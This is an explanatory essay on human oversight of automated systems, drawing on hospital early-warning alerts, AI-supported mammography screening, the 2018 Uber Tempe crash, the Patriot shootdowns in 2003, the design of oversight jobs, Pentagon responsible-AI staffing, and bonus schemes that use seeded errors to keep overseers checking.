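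1. **Prediction.** Every hour, a statistical model uses each patient's laboratory tests, vital signs and other records to estimate the risk that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next twelve hours. It raises an alert at a risk of 8% or more.
2. **Remote nurse.** The alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works away from the hospital and first reviews the patient's records.
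3. **Call to the ward.** The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Hospitals staff this role around the clock and give these nurses no regular patients of their own.
4. **Response.** The rapid-response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor, who can start a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff meet the program's standards.

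Ward staff never see the score. They saw it on their screens in a two-hospital pilot, and the results were encouraging. But when Kaiser Permanente expanded the program, it removed the displays for frontline clinicians, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*. The reason was alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms because there are so many. The model produces only about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, but most are false alarms in a practical sense. Among patients at the 8% threshold, about eleven in twelve will neither die nor need intensive care in the next twelve hours. A ward nurse who saw only those alerts would have good reason to start ignoring them because, unlike the remote nurses, she has other patients to look after.

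The twelve-hour warning also helps because staff don't have to respond to an alert immediately, so a nurse has time to read the records and a doctor has time to talk to the patient's family. The program still depends on staff noticing deterioration themselves, because at this threshold the model identifies only about 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate.

Kaiser Permanente started the program in its other 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare 15,487 hospital stays in which the patient triggered an alert with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered one, but the hospital had not started the program yet.

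Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjustment for age, illness, the hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that this meant about 520 fewer deaths a year (range, 209 to 831). They also looked for harm to ward patients who didn't trigger alerts, since staff might have neglected them, and found none.

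Before adjustment, mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals. This consistency is reassuring, but a general improvement in care across the region would produce the same pattern. The order in which hospitals started the program was also mostly not random. The three with the most expected deaths and emergencies went first, in a random sequence, and managers scheduled the other 16 by geography and the availability of the teams that set up the program. Because the comparison adjusts for time trends and each hospital's usual mortality, these problems probably don't explain the whole result, but a randomised trial would have been more convincing.

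### Which step saved the patients

Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't show whether the prediction, the remote nurses, the rapid-response nurses or the protocol was responsible for the results. The program also included training, because implementation teams made sure that clinical staff learned all its components. Kaiser Permanente therefore introduced training and redesign together, and no hospital in the study had only one of them.

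Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in what staff did, such as how often they measured vital signs and which treatments they gave. If the program saved lives because nurses and doctors acted earlier, something they did should have changed. It may have changed without showing up in the records, since the researchers couldn't tell exactly when clinicians acted or what they did after an alert. But the researchers say they can't rule out that a broad change in hospital culture produced the improvement.

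Studies of other warning systems give some evidence about the prediction step. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which clinicians saw automated alerts for only some patients. Those patients left hospital sooner than the others, but were no less likely to die there or to need intensive care. Escobar and colleagues also cite Bedoya and colleagues, who studied an automated version of a standard warning score and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Frontline nurses largely ignored the score, and clinicians complained about too many alerts.

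The prediction alone may therefore achieve little until somebody arranges for a person with time to deal with it. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research gives a similar explanation, crediting workflow and close collaboration as well as the software, although it is describing its own employer's program. The comparison is also loose, because the models differed as well as the workflows. A hospital group could test this explanation directly by randomly assigning patients to have their alerts sent either straight to the ward or through a remote nurse.

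Smaller hospitals might struggle to copy the arrangement even if it works. Kaiser Permanente spreads the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, and each hospital also pays for rapid-response nurses who have to be free when called.

### One radiologist or two

The best randomised evidence on sorting cases by risk comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

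*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading in 2021 and 2022. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

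| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

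Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more and narrowly succeeded. The safe conclusion is that reading most scans once, with AI, missed few or no additional cancers.

The increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have turned up as interval cancers. Some would have appeared at the next screening round, in which case treating them earlier might still have helped, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper takes the more optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

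Interval cancers are nonetheless a much better test of reviewers than a revert rate. If the software gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist reading the scan misses it too, the tumour will often become apparent within two years, and a doctor will record it. There is no such follow-up for bugs that reviewers miss in a program.

### What the sorting did, and what the marks did

MASAI changed two things at once, how many radiologists read a scan and what they saw on it. No group had only one of these changes, so the trial can't measure them separately, but some arithmetic helps. If a share *d* of scans gets two readings and the rest get one, 100 scans need 100 × (1 + *d*) readings instead of 200. A 44% reduction leaves 112 readings, so about 12% of the scans went to two radiologists. (This ignores any meetings to discuss difficult cases.)

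The sorting accounts for the time saved, but it can't easily explain why radiologists found more cancers. About 88% of scans had one reader instead of two, and the rest still had two, so detection would have stayed the same or fallen if everyone had read exactly as they used to. Something must have improved the reading itself, most likely the marks. Radiologists may also have searched harder when they knew a scan was in the high-risk group, or used some of the time they saved to read more slowly.

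A study with a different order of work supports the idea that the software adds something of its own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the software scored high enough went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked them out. This did better than ordinary double reading. The software couldn't have sharpened or biased the radiologists' first look, because they didn't know what it had found.

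That independence takes time, since two people still read every scan. MASAI's arrangement cuts the number of readings by nearly half, but it shows the radiologist the software's marks while she is still deciding, when automation bias can do the most damage. The results suggest that in Swedish screening the marks helped more than they misled, at least with that software and those radiologists.

Neither study varied how much training radiologists had in working with AI. This training would probably matter more under MASAI's workflow, where most scans have one reader instead of two. As in the earlier example of a second reader, training adds more when no colleague can catch what the first reader missed.

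## Roles: authority, job design and staffing

When a screening programme moves from two readers to one, the remaining radiologist's job changes even if her screen looks the same, because there is no second reader to catch what she misses. Much of a role consists of who else is involved and what each person is allowed to do. Managers can leave these facts unstated for years, until something goes wrong.

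Suppose the hospital's scan software starts missing bleeds one Saturday night, after a change to the scanner, and the radiologist on duty notices two misses within an hour. She can correct those two reports. To do more, she needs to know who has the authority to switch the software off for every patient before Monday, and whom to tell, since colleagues on the same shift may be relying on it. If the software has been clearing normal scans by itself, somebody else has to read them overnight. And if her managers would blame her for a backlog but not for bleeds that the software missed, she has a good reason to leave it running.

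A course can teach her the answers only if the hospital has already decided what they are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list by Sterz and colleagues of what an effective overseer needs. The five conditions from Gaube and colleagues already cover two of the items, power and knowledge. She must also be in control of herself, which she isn't if she is exhausted or drunk, and she must intend to do the job properly.

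Putting a person into the process is not enough to create an oversight role. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) draw on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person inside the process, which can't produce an output without her, and a person outside it who can prevent, change or override what it produces. On this account only the second person is an overseer, and someone who approves every output as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. That is stricter than ordinary usage, since a clerk who has to approve every decision and refuses the bad ones is surely overseeing something. But it explains how an organisation can have a human signature on every decision and still have nobody who could stop the system.

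### The safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail the job of the person in the driver's seat.

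The car, a modified Volvo, drove itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop. The employee at the wheel had to watch the system and the road and take control in an emergency, which made her both an overseer and an operator in the sense used here. On this trip she was streaming a television show on her phone.

| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
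| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that it can't avoid it within its braking limits |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Once the software could no longer avoid a crash, Uber's design kept it from braking hard just to soften the impact and relied on the operator instead. Nobody can do much in 1.2 seconds, so this could work only if she watched the road constantly and acted before that point. She had a clear view of the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was also the last safeguard, because Uber disabled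 Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving.

Uber had trained its operators for this kind of emergency in a course that lasted at least three weeks. The first week covered company policy, including a ban on phones, and driving the car manually. In the second, trainees drove on a closed track where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They learned what the automated system couldn't do, and practised sitting with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Those who passed a written test and a driving test spent a third week with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

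The operator told investigators that she and her colleagues routinely encountered jaywalkers on the job. The NTSB found that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash. She had the power to brake and knew what a pedestrian in the road meant, but her attention failed. A course on hazards may do little to keep an operator attentive after months of watching a car drive itself. This is only one crash, though, and the same course may have prevented others that the NTSB had no reason to count.

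### From two operators to one

When the Tempe operator began her training, each test car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road. The other, an "event tagger", sat beside them with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had fitted a tablet that made the note-taking simpler, and it told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The operator had started as a tagger and switched to training for the solo job on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

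A tagger in the next seat would have made it awkward for the operator to watch a television show, but might not have seen the pedestrian, because taggers spent part of their time looking at a laptop. According to the NTSB, the tablet made the monitoring task less complex, but the loss of the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

Operators also got little supervision from outside the car. The Tempe centre had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 cars. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash.

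Those 18 cases show that Uber knew some operators were ignoring their training. They don't show how common phone use was, since managers mostly looked where they already suspected something. The company had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. That job fell to the head of operations, who was therefore responsible both for running the cars and for judging whether it was safe to run them with one operator.

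The shifts were also hard to reconcile with what psychologists knew about vigilance. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours behind the wheel and recommended one every two and a half. Bainbridge had put the limit at about half an hour for watching a display on which little happens. People can presumably watch city traffic for longer because it is more eventful, but four and a half hours is a long time to expect someone to stay alert when they aren't driving.

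The NTSB lists the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. NTSB investigations don't assign fault, so these findings don't rank blame.

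### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in every car, and this time that person monitored the road as well as doing the tagging. Supervisors no longer had to find lapses themselves, because if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a supervisor a report. The supervisor then examined the video.

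The company also revised its training. New staff had at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, including practice in communicating with the other person on board, before they operated a car. Everyone had to recertify each year. Engineers kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and let Uber's own system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. They also made the software account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

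Uber changed the training, the role, the supervision, the software and the driving speed together, so nobody could tell from a better safety record afterwards which change mattered. The company simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reports that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. If the simulation is right, better software alone would have saved the pedestrian, even with one distracted operator at the wheel. For hazards the software can handle, an attentive operator and better software are substitutes. The operator still matters for hazards the engineers have not thought of, which in 2018 apparently included jaywalking.

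### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, which the Army asked to examine the human factors behind the shootdowns. Hawley has more than 35 years' experience of such systems. He also has a stake in the story, because he warned the Army about the system in 1992 and says the warning had no effect. The warning makes it hard to accuse him of hindsight, although his paper was unpublished at the time.

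In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in the first mode and allows one in the second. Hawley adds that operators in automatic mode had few opportunities to influence an engagement other than by halting it.

An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The risk of a mistake was tolerable there. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army emerged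 from the war with great confidence in it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was acting within its rules, which allowed firing in self-defence. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars.

Commanders then apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing operations at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The officer either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot what it implied. With no enemy missile to find, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

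The standby rule had given headquarters a way to stop the system, but it also gave an ordinary order a second meaning. The officer who gave that order wasn't thinking about the machine's settings. Requiring each battery to state its mode before changing a launcher's status might have exposed the mistake, but it would also have taken time that a crew facing a real missile may not have.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer, because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system.

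After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the rule, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight", and it was luck that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote. Moving the authority to stop a system up the hierarchy makes a wrong action less likely, but it helps only if the person who receives it has time to use it.

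### Rote drills and short postings

The 2003 crews were also poorly trained. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced the amount of training and the experience of its crews. Hawley says the courses were too short for such a complex system and aimed mainly at certifying crews for duty. The Army's own board criticised the courses for "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. An operator who has only practised procedures can handle the situations those procedures cover, but the software can already handle most of them.

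The way the Army assigns its people would have limited even a better course. According to Hawley, routine personnel practices move operators out of hands-on air battle jobs before they become proficient. He gives no figures, but suppose an operator needs 18 months in the job to become proficient, and a better course cuts this to 12. The course would double her months of proficient work from 6 to 12 if she stayed for two years, but would add none if the Army moved her after one. Skill grows gradually, so the course would be worth something even in a short posting. Still, an organisation can clearly waste good training by moving people on too early, without changing anything about the task.

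After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch. Its courses began to include incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors taught trainees to question the system's classification of a target. By 2017, however, the courses were not much longer and personnel practices had not changed. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

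This is consistent with the idea that better training does little without longer postings, but the evidence is weak. Hawley thinks the courses were still too short, so more training alone might have helped. He also gives no count of errors before or after the reforms, so they may have achieved more than his account suggests.

Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for the job of supervising a nearly autonomous system. The organisations he holds up as models, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, habitually watch for small signs of trouble. He warns that this habit is hard to copy, and that several of these organisations had to build a culture that put them at odds with the larger organisation around them.

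A legal duty did not settle the question of roles either. For about twenty years before Hawley wrote, a federal mandate had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. He says that nobody had clearly defined it and that decision makers accepted little more than a person sitting at the console. European firms would be making the same mistake if they tried to meet the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers with an organisational chart.

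### What makes oversight a bad job

In both Tempe and Iraq, the job was to watch a system that usually worked. The general who asked for the Patriot assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses at least had records to read and a colleague to call whenever an alert came in. An employer who wants overseers to stay attentive may therefore have to change their daily tasks as well as their training.

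Organisational psychologists call this work design. Under the widely used SMART model, work should be stimulating, allow mastery, and be autonomous, relational and tolerable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues applied the model to AI oversight after four workshops with experts from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points a language model had awarded to 82 student test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. The researchers told them that exam rules required a human check and asked them to think about how they would approach such a task in future.

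Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they expected the AI to be weak, or making sure borderline cases were fair. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. Designing the job only for the overseer's satisfaction is therefore risky, since the serious errors may well be in the tedious tests.

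The discussions that followed showed that participants wanted to understand their own role and responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. They then sketched screens on paper to meet these needs. Faas and colleagues combined the results with the SMART model to produce twelve design considerations. They did not test whether a screen based on these considerations would help overseers catch more errors.

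### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The later study followed a real oversight job for three months. A university statistics course gave its 159 students an AI learning assistant for their weekly exercises. The course's eight tutors, who also taught tutorials and marked homework, read logs of at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on undesirable answers. They reviewed conversations only after they had ended, so they could not stop a bad explanation before a student read it.

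One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors took part in two workshops and filled in four questionnaires. None of the researchers helped run the course. For the last weeks of the term, the researchers made six changes to the tutors' screens, including a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a way for tutors to share conversations or comments with each other.

| Feature of good work | What it means for an overseer | What the tutors experienced |
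| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulating | Varied skills, a task that seems worthwhile | Repetitive work, which the filter made more stimulating |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's own role, getting feedback | Doubt about whether their feedback had any effect, which persisted |
| Autonomous | Control over how and when to work | Mostly satisfactory |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues and with the people affected | Little contact with either. Sharing created a sense of community among tutors, who wanted to extend it to students |
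| Tolerable | A manageable load, no conflict with the AI's role | Mostly satisfactory |

The row on mastery is the most instructive. The tutors doubted that their feedback mattered, and for most of the term they were right. The lecturer sensibly wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them alter what students saw, so the course used the comments to update the assistant only once, as part of the changes late in the term. A better interface could not have shown the tutors an effect they weren't having, and Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't repair the missing link between intervention and result.

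Protecting students' privacy also contributed to the lack of contact with them. The logs carried no names, so a tutor who found a misleading explanation could not tell from the log which student had received it, or correct it in the next tutorial.

More training would probably have helped with only part of this. On average, the tutors rated their understanding of AI at 3.5 out of 5 and of language models at 3.25, so a course might have made them more certain of what to look for. But it would not have made the logs less repetitive or given their comments more influence.

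Eight people in one course are far too few for statistical tests, as Faas and colleagues acknowledge. The tutors also got all six changes at once near the end of term, when they had more practice and more reason to be tired of the task. The analysis covers what the tutors thought of the work, not how many bad answers they found. Bored overseers who doubt their influence will probably miss more, but the study didn't test this. The researchers could do so by adding known errors to the logs and comparing tutors who have the new screens with tutors who have the old ones.

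### Three people in ten posts

A well-designed role has no effect while it is vacant. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 about how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The department's Responsible AI Division had authority for ten posts. Military Times reports that it had filled three as of February 2026, and that officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office above the division was being restructured.

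The division helps to manage education about the guidelines that the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects should follow, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The missing staff would support this training rather than watch AI systems on a screen, so the shortage limits the training.

The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with one AI project. Officials said that better access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who know them, would help them apply AI responsibly. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of that uncertainty, and the ten selected projects can't represent all 300. Still, someone has to decide whether a system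 will be monitored in use before anyone can recruit or train people to do it.

The shortage also affected coordination. The division runs a working council where parts of the department can compare problems, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. Four parts of the department told the GAO they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter to define what its members must do or how often they should meet. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon write one and deal with the division's staffing needs.

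The GAO also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were incomplete as of April 2026, and that a lack of staff had held back further steps. Seven more people would plausibly have finished more of the work. However, the number of unfinished efforts measures administrative progress, and none of these figures shows whether the Pentagon's AI systems cause more harm than they would if the office were fully staffed.

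Filling the posts would also leave an older problem unsolved. GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Department of Defense (DoD) could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, which makes it hard to train the right people. The DoD Inspector General later found that the department had not clearly defined the responsibilities of its central AI office, because two founding documents were still drafts in June 2024.

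The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. But ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists an earlier recommendation that also remains open, to put someone in charge of identifying the AI workforce and set a timeline for doing it.

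## Incentives for people who supervise AI

An overseer can have the skill, time and authority to check an AI system's output and still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose a hospital's software is wrong on 1 scan in 1,000, and a radiologist gets 50 scans a day. If she accepts every result without checking it, she passes on only about one mistake a month.

She skips the check because her job gives her little reason to make it. This isn't necessarily automation bias, because she may know exactly how often the software fails. Better training might not change her mind, and could even confirm her view that the software is nearly always right.

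### Why rarer errors make checking more expensive

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI becomes more reliable, employers have to pay more to keep people vigilant. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

In Yin and colleagues' model, a worker receives an answer from an AI and chooses how much effort to put into checking it. More effort is more burdensome for her and catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The employer can see whether the final answers are right but not how much effort she made, and it can't pay her less than zero. She knows how often the AI errs and chooses the effort that leaves her best off. If her pay depends linearly on the number of right answers and she values every dollar equally, then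 as the AI's error rate p falls, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

The following example is a simplified version, not Bastani and Cachon's own model. The overseer either checks a case or doesn't. Checking costs her c, the AI errs with probability e, and a check catches an error with probability d. The employer pays a bonus B whenever no failure follows. She receives it with probability 1 − e if she doesn't check and 1 − e(1 − d) if she does. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by e·d, so she checks only if

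B ≥ c/(e·d)

The table uses c = $1 and d = 0.8.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per case | Failures prevented per 1,000 cases | Bonuses paid per failure prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $12.50 | 80 | About $150 |
| 1% | $125 | 8 | About $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | 0.8 | About $1.56 million |

An employer that pays supervisors a bonus for each case that goes well pays it on almost every case, because almost every case goes well whether or not anyone checks it. When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger to give supervisors the same incentive to check, and their checking prevents a tenth as many failures. The cost of preventing one failure therefore rises a hundredfold.

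At an error rate of 0.1%, preventing one failure takes $1,250 worth of checking, but getting people to do that checking takes $1.56 million in bonuses. If a failure would cost the hospital $100,000, the checking is clearly worthwhile, yet no sensible hospital would pay the bonuses. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, lists what rational managers might do instead: delay adopting better AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

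Some experimental evidence suggests that people check less when the AI seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The theory predicts this, although a confident answer might also relax someone who isn't weighing whether checking is worth the effort.

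The theory also assumes that overseers know the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens to effort when workers misjudge how capable the AI is. In the example above, an overseer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 0.1% will check for a bonus of $125, but would need $1,250 if she knew the true rate. A course that corrected her estimate could therefore lead her to check less.

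### Cheaper ways to pay for the same checking

Whether the sums are enormous depends on what the employer pays for. The next table compares five schemes at an error rate of 0.1%, with the same values of c and d. Each scheme gives the overseer just enough reason to check.

| What the employer does | Size of each payment | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays for every case without a failure | $1,250 | About $1,250 |
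| Pays for every 1,000 cases without a failure | About $2,200 | About $1.80 |
| Sorts the cases, and pays only for doubtful ones without a failure | $62.50 | About $3.10 |
| Charges her for each failure | $1,250, from her to the employer | About $1.00 |
| Pays for each error she catches | $1,250 | About $1.00 |

A bonus for a clean record over 1,000 cases is much cheaper because the employer pays it at most once, and an overseer who checks nothing will lose it nearly two times in three. This works only if the run of cases is long enough to include AI errors. If the AI improved until it erred once in 10,000 cases, the same scheme would cost about $13 a case. The employer could extend the run to 10,000 cases, but at 50 cases a day the overseer would wait 200 working days for her bonus. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is based only on accuracy, the amount required for a fixed number of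 tasks grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

The third row assumes that the software flags 5% of cases as doubtful and that these include all its errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is then 2%, so the bonus can be 20 times smaller, and the employer pays it on a twentieth of the cases. Real software sorts less accurately, but the calculation shows why an AI that fails in predictable places is cheaper to supervise. People can also learn to predict where an AI will fail. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls this a "third skill", beyond reviewing and repairing the AI's work.

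In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit.

The scheme in the fourth row costs little because the overseer rarely has to pay a fine. Even if she checks everything, she misses one AI error in five, so she expects to lose 25 cents a case in fines. The employer has to pay her about $1.25 a case to cover that loss and her effort, but it gets the 25 cents back. Few employment contracts allow such fines, but the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit can have a similar effect. Such penalties also punish careful people for honest misses, which gives them a reason to hide mistakes.

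Paying for caught errors costs just as little and requires no fines. The bonus is again $1,250, but the employer pays it in only 8 of every 10,000 cases.

### How a bonus changes the value of training

In the formula, training changes d, the chance that a check catches an error. Suppose a course raises d from 0.5 to 0.8, the employer pays $1,500 for each error caught, and 0.1% of cases contain an error. An untrained overseer expects to earn 75 cents by checking a case, which is less than the $1 it costs her, so she doesn't check it. A trained overseer expects to earn $1.20, so she checks it.

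| | No bonus | $1,500 per caught error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | Doesn't check, catches nothing | Doesn't check, catches nothing |
| Trained | Doesn't check, catches nothing | Checks, catches 80% of errors |

In this example, the strong claim that training helps only alongside other changes is true, and the same is true of the bonus. But this holds only for bonuses between $1,250 and $2,000. Above $2,000, untrained overseers also check, so the course only raises their catch rate from 50% to 80%. In a real department, the pattern would also be more gradual, because staff differ in skill and in how much they mind the work. Some would check without any bonus, and training would help them straight away.

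### Seeded errors

An employer who pays staff for catching errors has to confirm that the errors were real. When a radiologist changes the software's report, someone has to check whether she removed a mistake or introduced one. A bonus of $1,250 per caught error also gives her a reason to invent corrections. If the hospital wrongly accepted one invented correction in 500, she would earn an average of $2.50 for each one she invented, compared with $1 for each honest check.

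Seeded errors, the known mistakes that researchers plant in trials, can solve part of this problem in everyday work. Suppose the hospital plants them in 5% of cases and pays for every error she catches, real or planted. About 5.1% of her cases now contain an error, so the necessary bonus falls from $1,250 to about $24.50. The hospital still pays an average of about $1 a case, and she also spends time on the planted cases. But the hospital already knows the right answer for nearly all the errors it pays for. She also earns about two bonuses a day instead of one every 25 working days, which should hold her attention better.

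Yin and colleagues propose essentially this scheme. Companies that pay people to label data already use "gold" questions, whose answers the company knows, to screen workers and set bonuses. Ordinary gold questions don't solve the problem once the labeller has an AI assistant, because the assistant gets most of them right too. The employer therefore has to choose or create cases that the AI gets wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answer or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Real mistakes look more natural, but the supply is limited.

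The bonus proposed by Yin and colleagues works regardless of the AI's accuracy because the overseer's reward depends on how many errors the employer plants. In their simplest case, the overseer's effort equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the value she places on the bonus. In tests on survey and protein data, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80%. However, a formula set the labellers' effort, so these tests can't show how real people would respond. They also assume that overseers choose their effort before they see whether a case is real or planted. If overseers could spot the planted cases, they would check only those.

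### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used a similar method for many years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener should press a button when she sees a threat. The software then tells her either that the threat was fictional or that she missed it, and records the result.

The main measure is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener finds. It reflects her ordinary work better than a classroom test because she doesn't know which bags contain a projected threat. But she can reach a perfect hit rate by stopping every bag, so supervisors also need to count how often she stops harmless bags.

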